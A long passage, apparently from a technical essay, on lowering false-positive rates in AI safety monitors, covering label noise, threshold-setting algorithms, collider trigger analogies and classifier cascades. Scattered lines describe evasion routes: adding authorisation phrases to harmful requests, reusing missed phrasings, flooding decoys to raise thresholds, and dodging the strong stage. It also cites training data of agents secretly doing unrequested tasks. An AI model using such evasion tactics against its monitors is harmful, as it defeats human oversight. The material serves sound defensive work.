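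Kramár and colleagues at Google trained their cyberattack probes on both real and synthetic hard negatives. Security experts chose and labelled short harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. The team also generated longer conversations that seem to build up to an attack but never become malicious. On the test data, the probe they selected still flagged 6.7% of the short hard negatives and 11.5% of the longer ones, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding requests.

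Hard negatives can keep the overall FPR above its target even if they are rare. If one harmless conversation in 10,000 resembled an attack this closely and the monitor flagged 6.7% of such conversations, they alone would produce an FPR of 6.7 in a million. To reach one in a million, the monitor could flag at most 1% of them, even if it flagged no other harmless conversations.

Synthetic examples may not help much with real ones. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studied detectors for prompt injection, which is text meant to override a model's instructions. Its best detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.988 on ordinary test data. It still flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts on security and related topics from public datasets, and 48% of 600 harmless prompts written for the study to resemble attacks.

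When Shire and Kim added hand-written hard negatives to the training data, the false flags on their own prompts nearly disappeared, but those on the public prompts largely remained. Adding more hand-written examples did not close the gap. A higher threshold would not have helped much either, because the detector assigned an attack probability of at least 0.9 to about a third of all these harmless prompts. Shire and Kim did not test hard negatives drawn from the public datasets themselves, which would be the closest equivalent of mining. Still, their results are a good reason to mine live traffic first and use synthetic examples for cases missing from it.

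### How Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology rules

More training examples don't help if the labelling rules themselves require harmless requests to be flagged. Under the broad biology rules that Claude Fable 5 launched with, a labeller would probably have marked a question about a blood test for blocking, and retraining on that label would have reinforced the unnecessary blocking.

Anthropic trains these classifiers from written rules, which it calls a constitution. Cunningham and colleagues used a constitution to generate synthetic training conversations, so changing the rules also changes the labels. For the August update, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback. It then created new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology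 fallbacks by 85%.

The update was meant to let through biology lessons, everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, and more clinical work by health professionals. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, and so will some requests within the safety margin.

A developer who investigates a wrong flag needs to know whether the monitor misapplied the rules or followed them. If it misapplied them, the conversation belongs in the training data as a hard negative. If it followed them, someone has to decide whether the rule is worth the burden it puts on users.

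No rewriting will give dual-use requests a label that everyone accepts. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine researcher and an attacker posing as one could send the same request, and a monitor that reads only the text would have to give both the same score.

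Information from outside the conversation can help. For example, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to several models with more permissive biology safeguards. The text of a request can't reliably show that the user has a good reason, because anyone can claim one. The cybersecurity rules that Martin and Roger used treat phrases such as "my system" and "client pentest" as reasons to allow a request, and the lack of any stated authorisation as a reason to block it. An attacker who knows these rules can add such a phrase to a harmful request.

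Labellers can disagree about dual-use conversations at a rate higher than the target FPR. If one conversation in 1,000 is dual-use and two careful labellers disagree about a tenth of these, they disagree about 100 conversations in a million. A company can still set a target of one in a million if it puts dual-use conversations in their own class, reports the flag rate for that class separately, and applies the target only to conversations clearly harmless under its written rules.

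Rules about subject matter may also be harder to apply consistently than they appear. Two people independently labelled 200 of Shire and Kim's prompts. They disagreed only once on whether a prompt was benign, but about a quarter of the time on whether it was related to security.

### What a few wrong labels do

Suppose a company measures its monitor on conversations that it believes are harmless, but a share ε of them is harmful. If the monitor flags these at its usual recall, then

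apparent FPR = (1 − ε) × FPR + ε × recall

If ε is five in a million, a perfect monitor, which flags every harmful conversation and no harmless ones, appears to have an FPR of five in a million. To lower the apparent FPR to one in a million, the company would have to raise the threshold until the monitor missed 80% of the hidden harmful conversations.

Label errors also reduce an imperfect monitor's recall. In the normal model with an AUROC of 0.999, recall at an apparent FPR of one in a million falls from 35% with correct labels to 19%, because the true FPR is only 0.07 in a million, far stricter than the company intended. If ε is one in a million, recall falls only to 32%.

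In a random sample of traffic, ε can't be much larger than the prevalence of harm, so the problem is limited if harm is very rare. Datasets that people assemble and label can be much worse. *Protect* (2025), a paper on guardrails for businesses, reports that a teacher model disagreed with about 21% of the original labels in its safety data. Most of the corrections were to acceptable items originally labelled as failures. Such errors train the monitor to raise false alarms, though they don't hide harm in the harmless set.

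Random audits are far too imprecise to rule out a few errors per million. The single disagreement among 200 of Shire and Kim's prompts is consistent with an error rate of up to 2.8%. That is small compared with the 31% FPR they were measuring, but it is 28,000 errors per million. To show with 95% confidence that ε was below one in a million, a company would need to check about three million random conversations and find no harmful ones.

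Mining makes label errors more damaging because it selects the conversations that look most harmful. In the last row of the mining table, if labellers wrongly labelled 5% of the 900 harmful conversations as benign, they would add 45 of them to the 1,000 hard negatives. Retraining would then lower the monitor's scores for attacks like those it had just caught.

### The noise-adjusted Neyman-Pearson algorithm

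If a company knew how often its labels were wrong, it could correct the threshold. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, adapt the umbrella algorithm to do this. They showed that the original algorithm still limits the FPR when labels are wrong, but sets the threshold too high. Their correction uses two quantities:

- m₀, the share of cases labelled harmless that really are harmless
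- m₁, the share of cases labelled harmful that are in fact harmless

Let H(t) be the share of cases labelled harmful that score above a threshold t, and B(t) the same share for cases labelled harmless. B(t) is the apparent FPR, and it exceeds the true FPR by

D(t) = (1 − m₀) ÷ (m₀ − m₁) × (H(t) − B(t))

The company can measure H and B on its mislabelled data, so it needs only m₀ and m₁ to estimate D. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound on the apparent FPR and subtracts the estimate of D. It then picks the lowest threshold where the result is at most α. With perfect labels, D is zero and the method reduces to the original umbrella algorithm.

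Yao and colleagues tested the adjusted algorithm on simulated data with 2,000 cases of each label, 5% of them mislabeled. They set the error limit (α) at 10% and the permitted chance of exceeding it (δ) at 10%. The original algorithm never exceeded the limit but missed 27% of the other class. The adjusted algorithm exceeded the limit in 9% of trials, within the permitted 10%, and missed 20%. On real emails with artificial label errors, the adjustment reduced a random forest's miss rate from 15% to 12%.

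These gains depend on never overestimating how many labels are wrong. In the simulation, when the algorithm assumed that 7% of labels were wrong instead of 5%, it exceeded the limit in 46% of trials. Even with unbiased estimates, it exceeded the limit in about 20% of trials, twice the permitted rate, because an unbiased estimate is often too high. Yao and colleagues therefore rely on experts for cautious underestimates.

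For a monitor with a target FPR of one in a million, the estimates would have to be very precise. Suppose a company estimates that five in a million of the conversations it labeled harmless are actually harmful, and that the monitor's recall is 90%. It would subtract 4.5 in a million from the apparent FPR to correct for these errors, so it would accept an apparent FPR of up to 5.5 in a million. If only four in a million were actually harmful, the true FPR could be 1.9 in a million, almost twice the target.

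The correction also assumes that the monitor gives the hidden harmful conversations scores similar to those of the known ones. Their scores are probably lower, because whatever hid them from the labellers may also hide them from the monitor. If the monitor flagged only half of them, the true FPR in the example could reach 3.0 in a million, even if the company knew exactly how many hidden conversations there were.

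Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, note that the required knowledge is "rarely available in practice". They also show that the error rates can't in general be worked out from mislabelled data alone, because different combinations of error rates and true distributions can produce exactly the same data. They therefore assume that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a linear function of chosen features, which lets them estimate the error rates and the classifier together. In experiments, their method performed almost as well as one that was given the truth. But it also assumes that label errors don't depend on a case's content once its true class is fixed, and the linear assumption would be very hard to check in a tail that contains a few cases per million.

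### Reading the highest-scoring cases

A more practical solution is to correct the labels that affect the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* tests a method called Label-Trim, in which people label the 50 highest-scoring calibration cases and remove only the true outliers. Discarding the highest-scoring cases without reading them is quicker, but it can also remove inliers. The table shows average results on six image datasets with a target FPR of 1%.

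| Outliers in the calibration data | FPR if they stay in | FPR if the top scores go unread | FPR with Label-Trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Discarding cases without reading them pushes the FPR above its limit, because some are ordinary cases with high scores and removing those lowers the threshold too far. Label-Trim kept the FPR at or below its target and raised recall by between 17% and 79% compared with leaving the outliers in. The benefit was largest when the target FPR was below the share of outliers, as when a monitor has a target of one in a million and the data contain five hidden harmful cases per million.

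The umbrella algorithm may need even less reading. With 10 million held-out conversations, it allows four false flags, so the threshold is the fifth-highest harmless score. Staff can read down from the highest-scoring conversation and stop at the fifth harmless one, because the labels below that point barely affect the result. If ten of the conversations are harmful, staff will read at most 15. With 100 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, they will read at most 184. This is so little reading that a company doesn't need the noise-adjusted algorithm to set the threshold.

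If the readers mistakenly keep a harmful conversation as harmless, the threshold will be too high, which lowers recall but keeps the FPR within its limit. Discarding a harmless conversation as harmful makes the threshold too low. With 10 million conversations, wrongly discarding two of the highest-scoring harmless ones would raise the risk that the FPR exceeds one in a million from 3% to 13%. Doubtful conversations should therefore stay in the calibration set.

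### Training with few harmful examples

Mining can supply plenty of harmless examples, but a company may have only a few real examples of the harm it wants to detect. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested probes for spam and dishonesty trained on one to ten positive examples. On average, training with thousands of negatives gave better results than training with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

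They also used a language model to generate more positive examples. This improved the probes' performance about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but adding too many generated ones made the probes worse. Probes on larger models needed fewer positive examples.

These results suggest that a company should keep its surplus of harmless data instead of discarding most of it to balance the classes. But they come from only two tasks, and spam is much easier to recognise than a disguised request for help with a weapon. Recall is also hard to measure with so few harmful examples. Suppose a company held out ten attacks, which it then could not use for training, and the monitor caught nine. The company could be 95% confident only that recall on such attacks was at least 61%.

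### Borrowing examples from another domain

Where real examples are scarce, a company can train on a related kind of harm. Martin and Roger studied this with Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models. They trained each model to give the right one-token answer, and then tested it on different questions and transcripts. The training data came from four sources:

- 50,000 synthetic conversations about cyberattacks
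- 50,000 synthetic conversations about chemical weapons
- 25,000 film reviews, as a deliberately unrelated task
- transcripts of AI agents, some of which secretly carried out a task that nobody had requested

The main test used agent transcripts from two environments absent from the training data. Training only on the cyberattack conversations produced 75% of the improvement that came from training directly on agent transcripts. The cyberattack data also helped when some agent transcripts were available, and performance was still rising at 14 cyberattack examples per agent example.

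Some of the benefit may have little to do with knowledge of the related domain. Film reviews helped a surprising amount on a test of whether a model was hiding its reasoning, and Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's poor calibration on that test. The 75% figure is also an improvement in AUROC, and the whole agent dataset had only about 4,000 transcripts.

The training caused two kinds of failure, which Martin and Roger call overflowing and sticking. A monitor overflows when it applies a broader rule than the one in its prompt. For example, a model trained to flag cyberattacks also flagged chemical harms and misinformation when its prompt covered only cyberattacks. If a company used separate monitors for different harms, each with its own response, it could then apply the wrong response.

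Sticking is when a monitor keeps applying its old rule after its prompt changes. When Martin and Roger asked a trained model whether the user was French, it still answered yes when the conversation was about cyberattacks, although it had answered correctly before training. If a company made a policy change like Anthropic's biology update only in the monitor's prompt, a fine-tuned monitor might still enforce the old rules on familiar kinds of request.

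Training the model afterwards to follow general instructions largely corrected both failures, with only a slight loss of performance on the original task. The order mattered because each classification example trains the model on one token, while the average instruction example has about 4,000. Martin and Roger found that most of the benefit disappeared when they shuffled 3,000 classification examples among 200,000 instruction examples, but not when they trained on the classification examples first.

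## Filtering in stages, from collider triggers to classifier cascades

A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on all traffic and passes only the suspicious cases to classifiers that need more, which makes it practical to use a thorough monitor. It can also produce a very low false-positive rate, but only if each later stage can still identify harmless cases that the earlier stages wrongly flagged. Particle physicists have filtered data this way for decades, and they keep fewer than one event in 10,000.

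### The trigger at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) brings bunches of protons together about 40 million times a second. Two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, record the particles produced. Each crossing of two bunches is called an event. An ATLAS event takes up about 3 megabytes, so storing every ATLAS event would require about 120 terabytes a second. Both detectors therefore have a trigger, a system that selects which events to keep.

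*The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) describes two stages. Custom electronics first decide whether to keep each event within 2.5 microseconds, using coarse readings from only some of the instruments. Software running on about 56,000 processor cores then reconstructs the remaining events in increasing detail.

| Stage | Events a second | Per million crossings |
|---|---|---|
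| Bunch crossings | 40,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Kept by the hardware | 100,000 | 2,500 |
| Kept by the software | 3,000 | 75 |

The figures for CMS are similar. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) reports that its hardware passes up to 110,000 events a second and its software keeps a few thousand. The same paper reports that crossings average about 30 million a second because some of the slots for bunches are empty. At that rate, ATLAS keeps about 100 events per million crossings.

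The High-Luminosity LHC, an upgraded collider, should start taking data in 2030, with more collisions and more complex events. CMS will then also give its hardware stage the tracks of charged particles. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that a small neural network using these tracks improves selection of the rare production of two Higgs bosons by roughly 15%. Better information at this stage matters because later stages can't recover events discarded there.

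### How physicists spend a fixed rate

The detector's electronics limit the ATLAS hardware stage to 100,000 events a second, and storage and computing limit the software stage's output. Physicists divide the allowed event rates among hundreds of selections, together called the trigger menu. In one example for the main data stream, ATLAS allots about 490 events a second to jets (sprays of particles), 290 to muons, 270 to electrons and 40 to unusual tracks.

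*High Multiplicity Trigger for Long-Lived Particles in CMS detector* (2026) shows how physicists set the thresholds for a single selection. They maximised the share of signal events kept while holding the trigger rate to a reasonable level, which they estimated from randomly recorded crossings. They set stricter thresholds where background was heavier. This is the Neyman-Pearson problem with a limit on the flag rate instead of the FPR.

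An AI company that runs several monitors has to divide its false positives in the same way. Ten monitors with an FPR of one in a million each can together flag up to ten harmless cases in a million. Let fᵢ be the FPR of monitor i and wᵢ the value of catching all the harm it looks for. If the monitors rarely flag the same cases, the best division of a total budget F is the one that maximises

Σ wᵢ × recallᵢ(fᵢ), subject to Σ fᵢ ≤ F

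The best division of the budget makes wᵢ times the slope of the recall curve equal for every monitor that receives a share. This rarely means giving every monitor the same FPR. If allowing one more false flag would raise weighted recall more in the biology monitor than in the cyberattack monitor, the company should move some of the budget to biology.

Physicists also measure how recall, which they call efficiency, changes near a threshold. Suppose a selection requires a jet's measured energy to be at least 100 GeV, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 10 GeV. It keeps 16% of jets whose true energy is 90 GeV, 50% at 100 GeV and 98% at 120 GeV. Analysts often use only events far enough above the threshold that the trigger keeps practically all of them. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes a CMS search that required pairs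 of jets to have a combined mass above 1,455 GeV for this reason.

A monitor's measured recall depends on how explicit the requests in the test set are. If a monitor catches 99% of explicit requests for help with a weapon and 40% of veiled ones, its recall is 93% on a test set with 10% veiled requests and 52% on one with 80%. Instead of reporting a single figure, evaluators could plot recall against how explicit a request is.

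When a useful kind of event is far too common to keep in full, physicists set a prescale of N, which keeps a random one in N. Each kept event then counts as N in the analysis. ATLAS runs many support selections this way to measure efficiency and background, each recording around one event a second or less. In the collider's second run, these selections took up a large share of the software stage's output, about 15%.

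A company could prescale the conversations that score just below its threshold. If there are 100,000 of these a day, reading one in 1,000 means reading 100 a day, and each harmful one found represents about 1,000 harmful conversations that the monitor missed.

Both detectors also record some crossings at random, whether or not the trigger would have accepted them. *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (Emami, Tosciri and colleagues, 2026) uses such a stream from CMS, which requires only that a bunch of protons was present. Physicists can run any proposed selection on this stream to see what rate it would produce. Without random records, they would have data only on events that the existing trigger accepted.

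A random sample seldom contains very rare events, so ATLAS also uses an "enhanced bias" sample of roughly a million events, chosen so that rare kinds are well represented, in addition to its random records. It runs new trigger software on this sample before deployment. An AI company could likewise sample high-scoring conversations more often than low-scoring ones and use weights to correct for the difference.

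ATLAS has two other practices that suit monitors. For some common events, it stores only a summary of about 4.5 kilobytes, 0.3% of the full size, which lets it record 5,000 extra jet events a second. When the software crashes or runs out of time before deciding, ATLAS writes the event to a separate stream and examines it later. Monitors need a similar rule for failures because Cunningham and colleagues found during red-teaming that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks.

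### Neural networks that select unusual events

Most selections look for something physicists thought of in advance. CMS added two neural networks, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to its hardware stage to catch events that don't fit any existing selection. Both learn from randomly recorded crossings, with no examples of the new physics they might find.

*Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) explains how AXOL1TL and CICADA use autoencoders to detect unusual collisions. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on ordinary collisions, it reconstructs them well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. AXOL1TL reads a list of up to 18 particles and jets plus the missing energy, while CICADA reads an 18-by-14 grid of energy deposits. To save time, the original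 AXOL1TL ran only the compressing half of its network and calculated an approximate score from the output. CICADA uses a smaller network trained to imitate the full autoencoder.

Physicists set the thresholds for both networks by rate. AXOL1TL has five settings, from very tight to very loose. CMS estimated that AXOL1TL, at 1,000 events a second (25 per million crossings), would improve the efficiency for one hypothetical Higgs decay by 46% over the rest of the hardware trigger. Giacalone reports that the fifth version of AXOL1TL is more efficient than the fourth on most test signals at equal total rate.

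In 2024 the two networks selected more than four billion events, according to CMS (2026). Almost 740 million of these, about 18%, were events that no other hardware selection would have kept. Only those unique events add to the total rate, and according to Vami they make up less than 1% of it. The same accounting would suit a company considering another monitor, because a false flag adds little extra burden when an existing monitor already flags the conversation.

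ATLAS runs an anomaly trigger, GELATO, at much lower rates. Its hardware stage passes one event a second, and its software stage passes one every ten seconds, or one in 400 million crossings. The target rates are 500 events a second for the hardware stage and 10 a second for the software stage, which is one in four million crossings. A neural network can therefore run at a flag rate well below one in a million if its operators raise the threshold far enough. GELATO's recall for new physics is unknown because no new physics has been found to test it on.

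### Where the comparison with monitors fails

The trigger limits the total number of events kept, whereas a monitor should limit false positives. The difference matters when harmful conversations become more common. On the example service with 100 million conversations a day, a monitor with 90% recall and an FPR of one in a million raises about 190 flags a day when 100 conversations are harmful. If an attack spreads online and 10,000 become harmful, the monitor raises about 9,100 flags at the same threshold. Holding flags at 190 would mean raising the threshold until the monitor caught fewer than 2% of the attacks.

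Emami and colleagues tested automatic control of this kind for the LHC, where it makes sense because the beams weaken over several hours, typical energies fall, and a fixed threshold would leave part of the budget unused. An AI company can reasonably cap flags to protect against a malfunctioning monitor, but hitting the cap should alert staff, not silently change the threshold. Otherwise attackers could send a flood of decoys to raise the threshold so that the real request goes unflagged.

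Physicists also understand their background far better than developers of AI monitors do. They can simulate most ordinary collisions from established theory, and the underlying physics doesn't change, whereas no theory predicts what people will ask a language model next month. Even with this advantage, CMS warns that changes in the beam or the detector can shift its anomaly scores, so the scores need monitoring and the model needs periodic retraining.

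Most importantly, an AI monitor faces attackers who try to evade it, and a collider trigger does not. A trigger that keeps 95% of the events from some decay today will keep about 95% tomorrow, so physicists can correct for the missing 5%. If a monitor catches 95% of attacks, an attacker who finds a phrasing among the 5% it misses can use that phrasing every time and share it.

Errors also have different consequences for a trigger than for an AI monitor. Nearly all the events that a trigger keeps are background, but keeping one uses only storage and computing, and CMS draws its conclusions from the statistics of large samples, never from a single event. Keeping an event is therefore closer to an escalation than to a refusal or a ban. But a rejected event is lost permanently, while an AI company that keeps its logs can run a better monitor over them later.

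### The arithmetic of a cascade

Paul Viola and Michael Jones popularised cascades in machine learning with a face detector in 2001. In their well-known example, each of ten stages passes 99% of faces and 30% of everything else, so

recall = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

FPR = 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 6 in a million

An FPR of 30% is easy to achieve, and twelve such stages would reach an FPR of about 0.5 in a million with 89% recall, so a very low FPR looks easy to achieve too. The cascade also needs little computation, because a harmless case goes through only about 1.4 stages on average.

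For any cascade of K stages,

FPR = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

where f_k is the share of harmless cases reaching stage k that stage k passes on. The formula is always exact, but only f₁ is an error rate on ordinary traffic. The harmless cases that reach stage ten are the 20 in a million that fooled all nine earlier stages, and stage ten must still reject 70% of them.

Viola and Jones handled this by training each stage on the false positives of the stages before it. This builds hard-negative mining into the design, and it needs just as much data. Collecting 1,000 harmless cases to train stage ten would require starting with about 51 million.

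Recall multiplies in the same way, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the first stage's. If the first stage clears 10% of attacks, no later stage can bring recall above 90%.

### When stages make the same mistakes

Suppose one harmless conversation in 10,000 comes from someone such as a virologist, whose work looks dangerous to every stage. Each stage passes these conversations 90% of the time and other harmless ones 30% of the time. Measured on ordinary traffic, every stage has an FPR of 30%, exactly as in Viola and Jones's example. After ten stages, however, the cascade flags

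0.0001 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9999 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 35 + 6 = 41 in a million

This is seven times the product of the separate rates, and 85% of the wrong flags fall on the virologists. By stage ten, their conversations make up most of the harmless ones still in the cascade, so that stage passes on 70% of the harmless conversations it receives instead of 30%. Adding more stages of the same kind barely helps. Reaching a false-positive rate of one in a million would take 44 stages in total, and recall would fall to 64%.

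Errors can also be correlated without a distinct group of hard cases. The next table uses the earlier normal model, with two monitors that each have an AUROC of 0.999. The correlation is between their scores on cases of the same class. In the middle column, the system flags a case only if both monitors flag it, each with an FPR of one in 1,000. In the last column, it averages the two scores and sets one threshold for an FPR of one in a million.

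| Correlation | FPR when both must flag, per million | Recall of the averaged score at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 7 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 54 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 264 | 44% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 35% |

If two monitors make independent errors, mediocre thresholds on each are enough for a combined false-positive rate (FPR) of one in a million. At a correlation of 0.5 the combined rate is 54 times higher, and at 0.8 the second monitor removes only about three quarters of the first one's false positives. The last column shows how much a second monitor improves recall. Either monitor alone has a recall of 35% at this FPR. Adding an independent monitor raises that to 92%, while adding a highly correlated one helps little.

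The averaged score also has higher recall than requiring both tests to flag a case. With independent errors and the same FPR of one in a million, averaging gives 92% recall, compared with 81% when both must flag. Requiring both misses a case that falls just short of one threshold, even if it far exceeds the other.

A company can control the FPR without knowing the correlation by treating the whole cascade as a single monitor. It gives every case that the first stage clears the lowest possible score, then applies the umbrella algorithm to the final score. The second stage, which takes more compute, has to run only on the held-out cases that the first stage escalates. If the first stage escalates 5.5% of traffic, calibrating on 10 million harmless conversations requires about 550,000 runs of the second stage. Multiplying the stages' separately measured rates would take less compute but would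 not guarantee the cascade's FPR.

### Anthropic's cascade

The first stage of Anthropic's production jailbreak monitor is a probe. If the probe's score crosses a low threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The system then adds the two logits, using the weights given earlier (0.55 and 0.45), and compares the sum with a final threshold.

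The sum lets either score compensate for the other. If the final threshold were a logit of 3, an exchange with a probe logit of 2 would need a classifier logit of 4.2 to trigger a refusal. With a probe logit of 6, the system would refuse even if the classifier rated the exchange as slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful.

The probe can be fairly weak because the conversations it flags are escalated to the classifier, not refused. In the normal model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 catches only 50% of attacks at an FPR of 0.05%, but 95% at 5.5%. The low threshold also makes evasion harder, since an attack avoids the classifier only if its probe score is below those of the top 5.5% of traffic. For biology, OpenAI uses a different first stage, a fast classifier that checks whether the content is about biology. Filtering by topic saves money but doesn't protect biologists from false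 flags, because their conversations all go on to the next stage.

Computing cost was a major reason for the design. Cunningham and colleagues' earlier comparison of cheap monitors gives the cost for harmless traffic as

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on one case and f is the share that the first stage escalates. In the January 2026 study, they compared the cost of four systems with their rebuilt version of the 2025 design:

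| System | First stage | Share escalated | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | None | – | 100 |
| Single classifier | None | – | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Language model a third the cost of the second | About 10% | 27.8 |
| Production system | Probe | About 5.5% | 3.5 |

The first stage of the two-stage cascade used 77% of the compute, because a small language model still had to process all the traffic. Even if it had escalated nothing, the cascade would have used a third as much compute as running the second stage on all traffic. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier produced a threefold saving by itself, so the cascade contributed less than a factor of two.

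A probe eliminates most of the remaining computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. The 2025 system added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. If the rebuilt version added about the same amount, the production system adds less than 1%.

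The probe also makes somewhat different mistakes from a classifier that reads only the text. On exchanges from red-teamers, the rank correlation between its scores and the Haiku-based classifier's was lower than that between the scores of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier let through fewer attacks than combining the two text classifiers, even though the pair of text classifiers takes more compute to run. The weights for each combination were chosen on the test data, which slightly inflates every combination's results, but equal weights did almost as well.

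This evidence concerns attacks, however, and the FPR depends on the correlation across harmless conversations. The evidence from live traffic is less encouraging. The two-stage cascade cleared about 90% of traffic at its first stage, so with independent errors it should have flagged about a tenth as much as a single classifier. Instead, it flagged 0.036% of traffic, compared with 0.038% for the single classifier. The comparison is rough, since the classifiers were different versions and some flags were correct. Still, it suggests that the first stage sent on nearly everything the second would wrongly flag, so the cascade, though it saved computation, hardly reduced false positives.

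In Cunningham and colleagues' earlier comparison of low-compute monitors, a cascade did sometimes perform slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, even without combining the scores. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which let the weak first stage remove more would-be false positives than true positives. They also warn that the gain on a fixed test set may disappear against real attackers, who can keep a request from reaching the strong model just by getting the weak one to classify it as safe.

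### Google's two thresholds

Google's cascade for cyberattack requests lets the probe decide the clear cases in both directions. Kramár and colleagues use a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the request counts as harmless.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the request counts as harmful.
- In between, a large language model decides.

To choose the thresholds, they start by sending every validation case to the language model. They then move cases to the probe from either end of the score range, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per call saved. This gives the lowest error available for each number of language model calls.

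In their tests, the best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting still beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more cases to Flash eventually made the results worse, because the probe was right about some cases Flash got wrong. The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the savings are much better established than the gain in accuracy. The test data also contains far more attacks than live traffic, so the share sent to Flash in deployment could be quite different from 8%.

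The design suits Google's aim, which is a good balance of errors at low cost, but it would need changes for an FPR of one in a million. The FPR of such a cascade is

share of harmless cases at or above τ₂ + share that fall in between and that the language model flags

Because of the first term, the probe alone would need an FPR below one in a million at τ₂. A company with that target would do better to drop the upper threshold and require a second opinion on everything.

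The second term is also a problem, because the language model gives only a yes or no, which leaves no threshold to raise. Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests. If 8% of harmless traffic reached it and its errors were independent of the probe's, this term alone would be 240 in a million. Although Flash is the larger model, it was also worse than the probe on the borderline cases most likely to reach it. It flagged 14% of the short hard negatives and 20% of the longer ones, about twice the probe's rates.

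### Adding a third stage

Anthropic's cascade flags about 500 queries in a million, and nearly all of them are probably harmless. A third stage could examine these with a much stronger model. Because so few queries would reach it, this stage would add only about 1% to the cost of the service, even if checking a query cost 20 times as much as answering it.

Accuracy is the harder requirement. To bring the FPR down to one in a million, the third stage would have to clear 99.8% of the harmless queries that both the probe and the classifier flagged. If it wrongly flagged 14% of them, as Flash did with Google's short hard negatives, about 70 in a million would remain. If it cleared 98%, ten in a million would remain. On a service with 100 million queries a day, that would leave 1,000 cases a day for people to read as a last stage.

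Some responses can start before the last stage finishes. ATLAS stores a brief summary of common events and the full record of rarer ones, and a company could similarly match its responses to its stages. A flag from the first two stages could trigger a fallback within seconds, while a slower third stage determines whether anyone should review the account. The strict FPR would then apply only to the review, and an attack that the third stage wrongly cleared would still have triggered the fallback.

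A third model that reads the same text is likely to repeat many of the first two models' mistakes, especially if all three learned from labels based on the same rules. A monitor that also uses evidence from outside the exchange, such as what the user has asked over the past year, should make errors that are less correlated with theirs.

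## Combining scores over tokens, conversations and accounts

A year of a user's messages gives a monitor more evidence than a single exchange, but also more chances to make a mistake. If a company acts on any flag, the false-positive rate grows almost in proportion to the number of checks. Requiring several flags can greatly reduce the rate if errors are nearly independent, but it delays action against real attackers.

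### How repeated checks add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a share f of harmless messages and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false flag in n messages is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

This is about n × f when n × f is small, and usually lower if errors are correlated.

If a user sends 10,000 messages a year, about 27 a day, an FPR of one in a million per message gives them a 1% chance of being falsely flagged each year. A company that banned people on a single flag would need an FPR of one in ten billion per message to keep false bans to one in a million per account-year. Setting a threshold that strict with the umbrella algorithm would take about 30 billion harmless messages.

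A company could instead calibrate on whole accounts by applying the umbrella algorithm to each account's highest score of the year. This requires only about three million harmless accounts and allows for any correlation between one user's messages. But the threshold would still be very high if errors on different messages were independent. In the normal model with an AUROC of 0.999, recall per message falls from 35% at a false-positive rate of one in a million to about 2% at one in ten billion.

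### Very long prompts

The same inflation happens inside a single prompt when a probe scores every token and keeps the highest score. Kramár and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini with harmless coding requests surrounded by whole software repositories. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Every probe in the table except the one in the last row was trained only on short prompts.

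| How the probe combines token scores | Short harmless prompts flagged | Very long harmless prompts flagged | Very long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Plain average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average of all tokens | 0.3% | 0% | 87.9% |
| Highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
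| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The probe in the first row has 20 scoring functions, called heads, that run in parallel. It adds up each head's highest score anywhere in the prompt. A longer prompt can raise these maximums but never lower them. The jump from 1.1% to 82.1% is what 153 independent chances at the short-prompt rate would produce.

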